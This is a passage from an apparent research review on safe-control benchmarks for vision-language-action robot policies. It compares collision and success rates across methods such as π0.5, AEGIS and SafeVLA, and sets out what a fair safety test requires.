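The planner, which had exact information about the scene, succeeded in 87% of episodes on the same test with no collisions, 36 points more than π0.5. Preventing every collision could raise π0.5's success rate by at most 10 points, so most of the gap comes from π0.5's lack of skill at the task, which a shield cannot fix.

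More demonstrations helped only slightly. Training π0.5 on 500 per task instead of 50 raised success from 48.9% to 51.3% and lowered collisions from 12.7% to 10.0%, but these differences could be due to chance.

When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from a tabletop task, π0.5 moved straight to the target, although its demonstrations had curved around the obstacles. The policy had not simply memorized detours, so safe demonstrations need not make a robot take the longer path when nothing is in the way.

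None of the policies in *LIBERO-Safety* had a shield or a cost limit, so the paper does not compare ways of enforcing safety. Its episodes also end at a collision, so the results cannot show whether the robot would have gone on to complete the task.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison starts every method from the same base policy and reports how often that policy enters the forbidden region before any safety measure is added. The AEGIS results show how much this matters. For fine-tuning, the test should also include a base policy whose demonstrations passed through the region, because a policy trained on collision-free demonstrations has already partly learned to avoid it.

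A fair comparison also requires giving each method the same information about the forbidden region. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects a whole action chunk while the policy is still generating it. On SafeLIBERO, the paper reports 82.8% of episodes without a collision and 81.6% task success, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. But its method took obstacle positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures match those in *VLSA*, where the shield had to find obstacles with cameras. Testing both methods with exact positions and again with cameras would separate the benefit of better control from that of better information.

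The interaction budget should cover everything a method uses to learn. SafeDojo gave all the trained policies the same number of updates, but its own method also needed 1,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks and a video model with 14 billion parameters. SafeVLA needed more live attempts in the simulator. The better choice depends on whether the user is short of computing power or of safe opportunities to practise.

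Researchers should count training violations from the first recorded attempt, because a collision while collecting data for a safety critic damages a real arm as much as one during fine-tuning. They should report these violations separately from those of the finished policy. Park, Zhang and colleagues set a useful example for the finished policy in their tests of KNOWS, where they report task success, collisions and safe success separately. Readers can use those three rates to work out how often the policy succeeded or failed, with and without a collision.

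The test also needs enough episodes to detect the differences it is meant to measure. When success rates are near 50%, a test with 800 episodes per method has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same probability would take nearly 10,000 episodes per method, or fewer if every method faced the same starting layouts. At least some of the forbidden regions should be empty space, such as the space above an open container, so that entering them has no effect on the task. The simulator can still record every entry from the arm's position.
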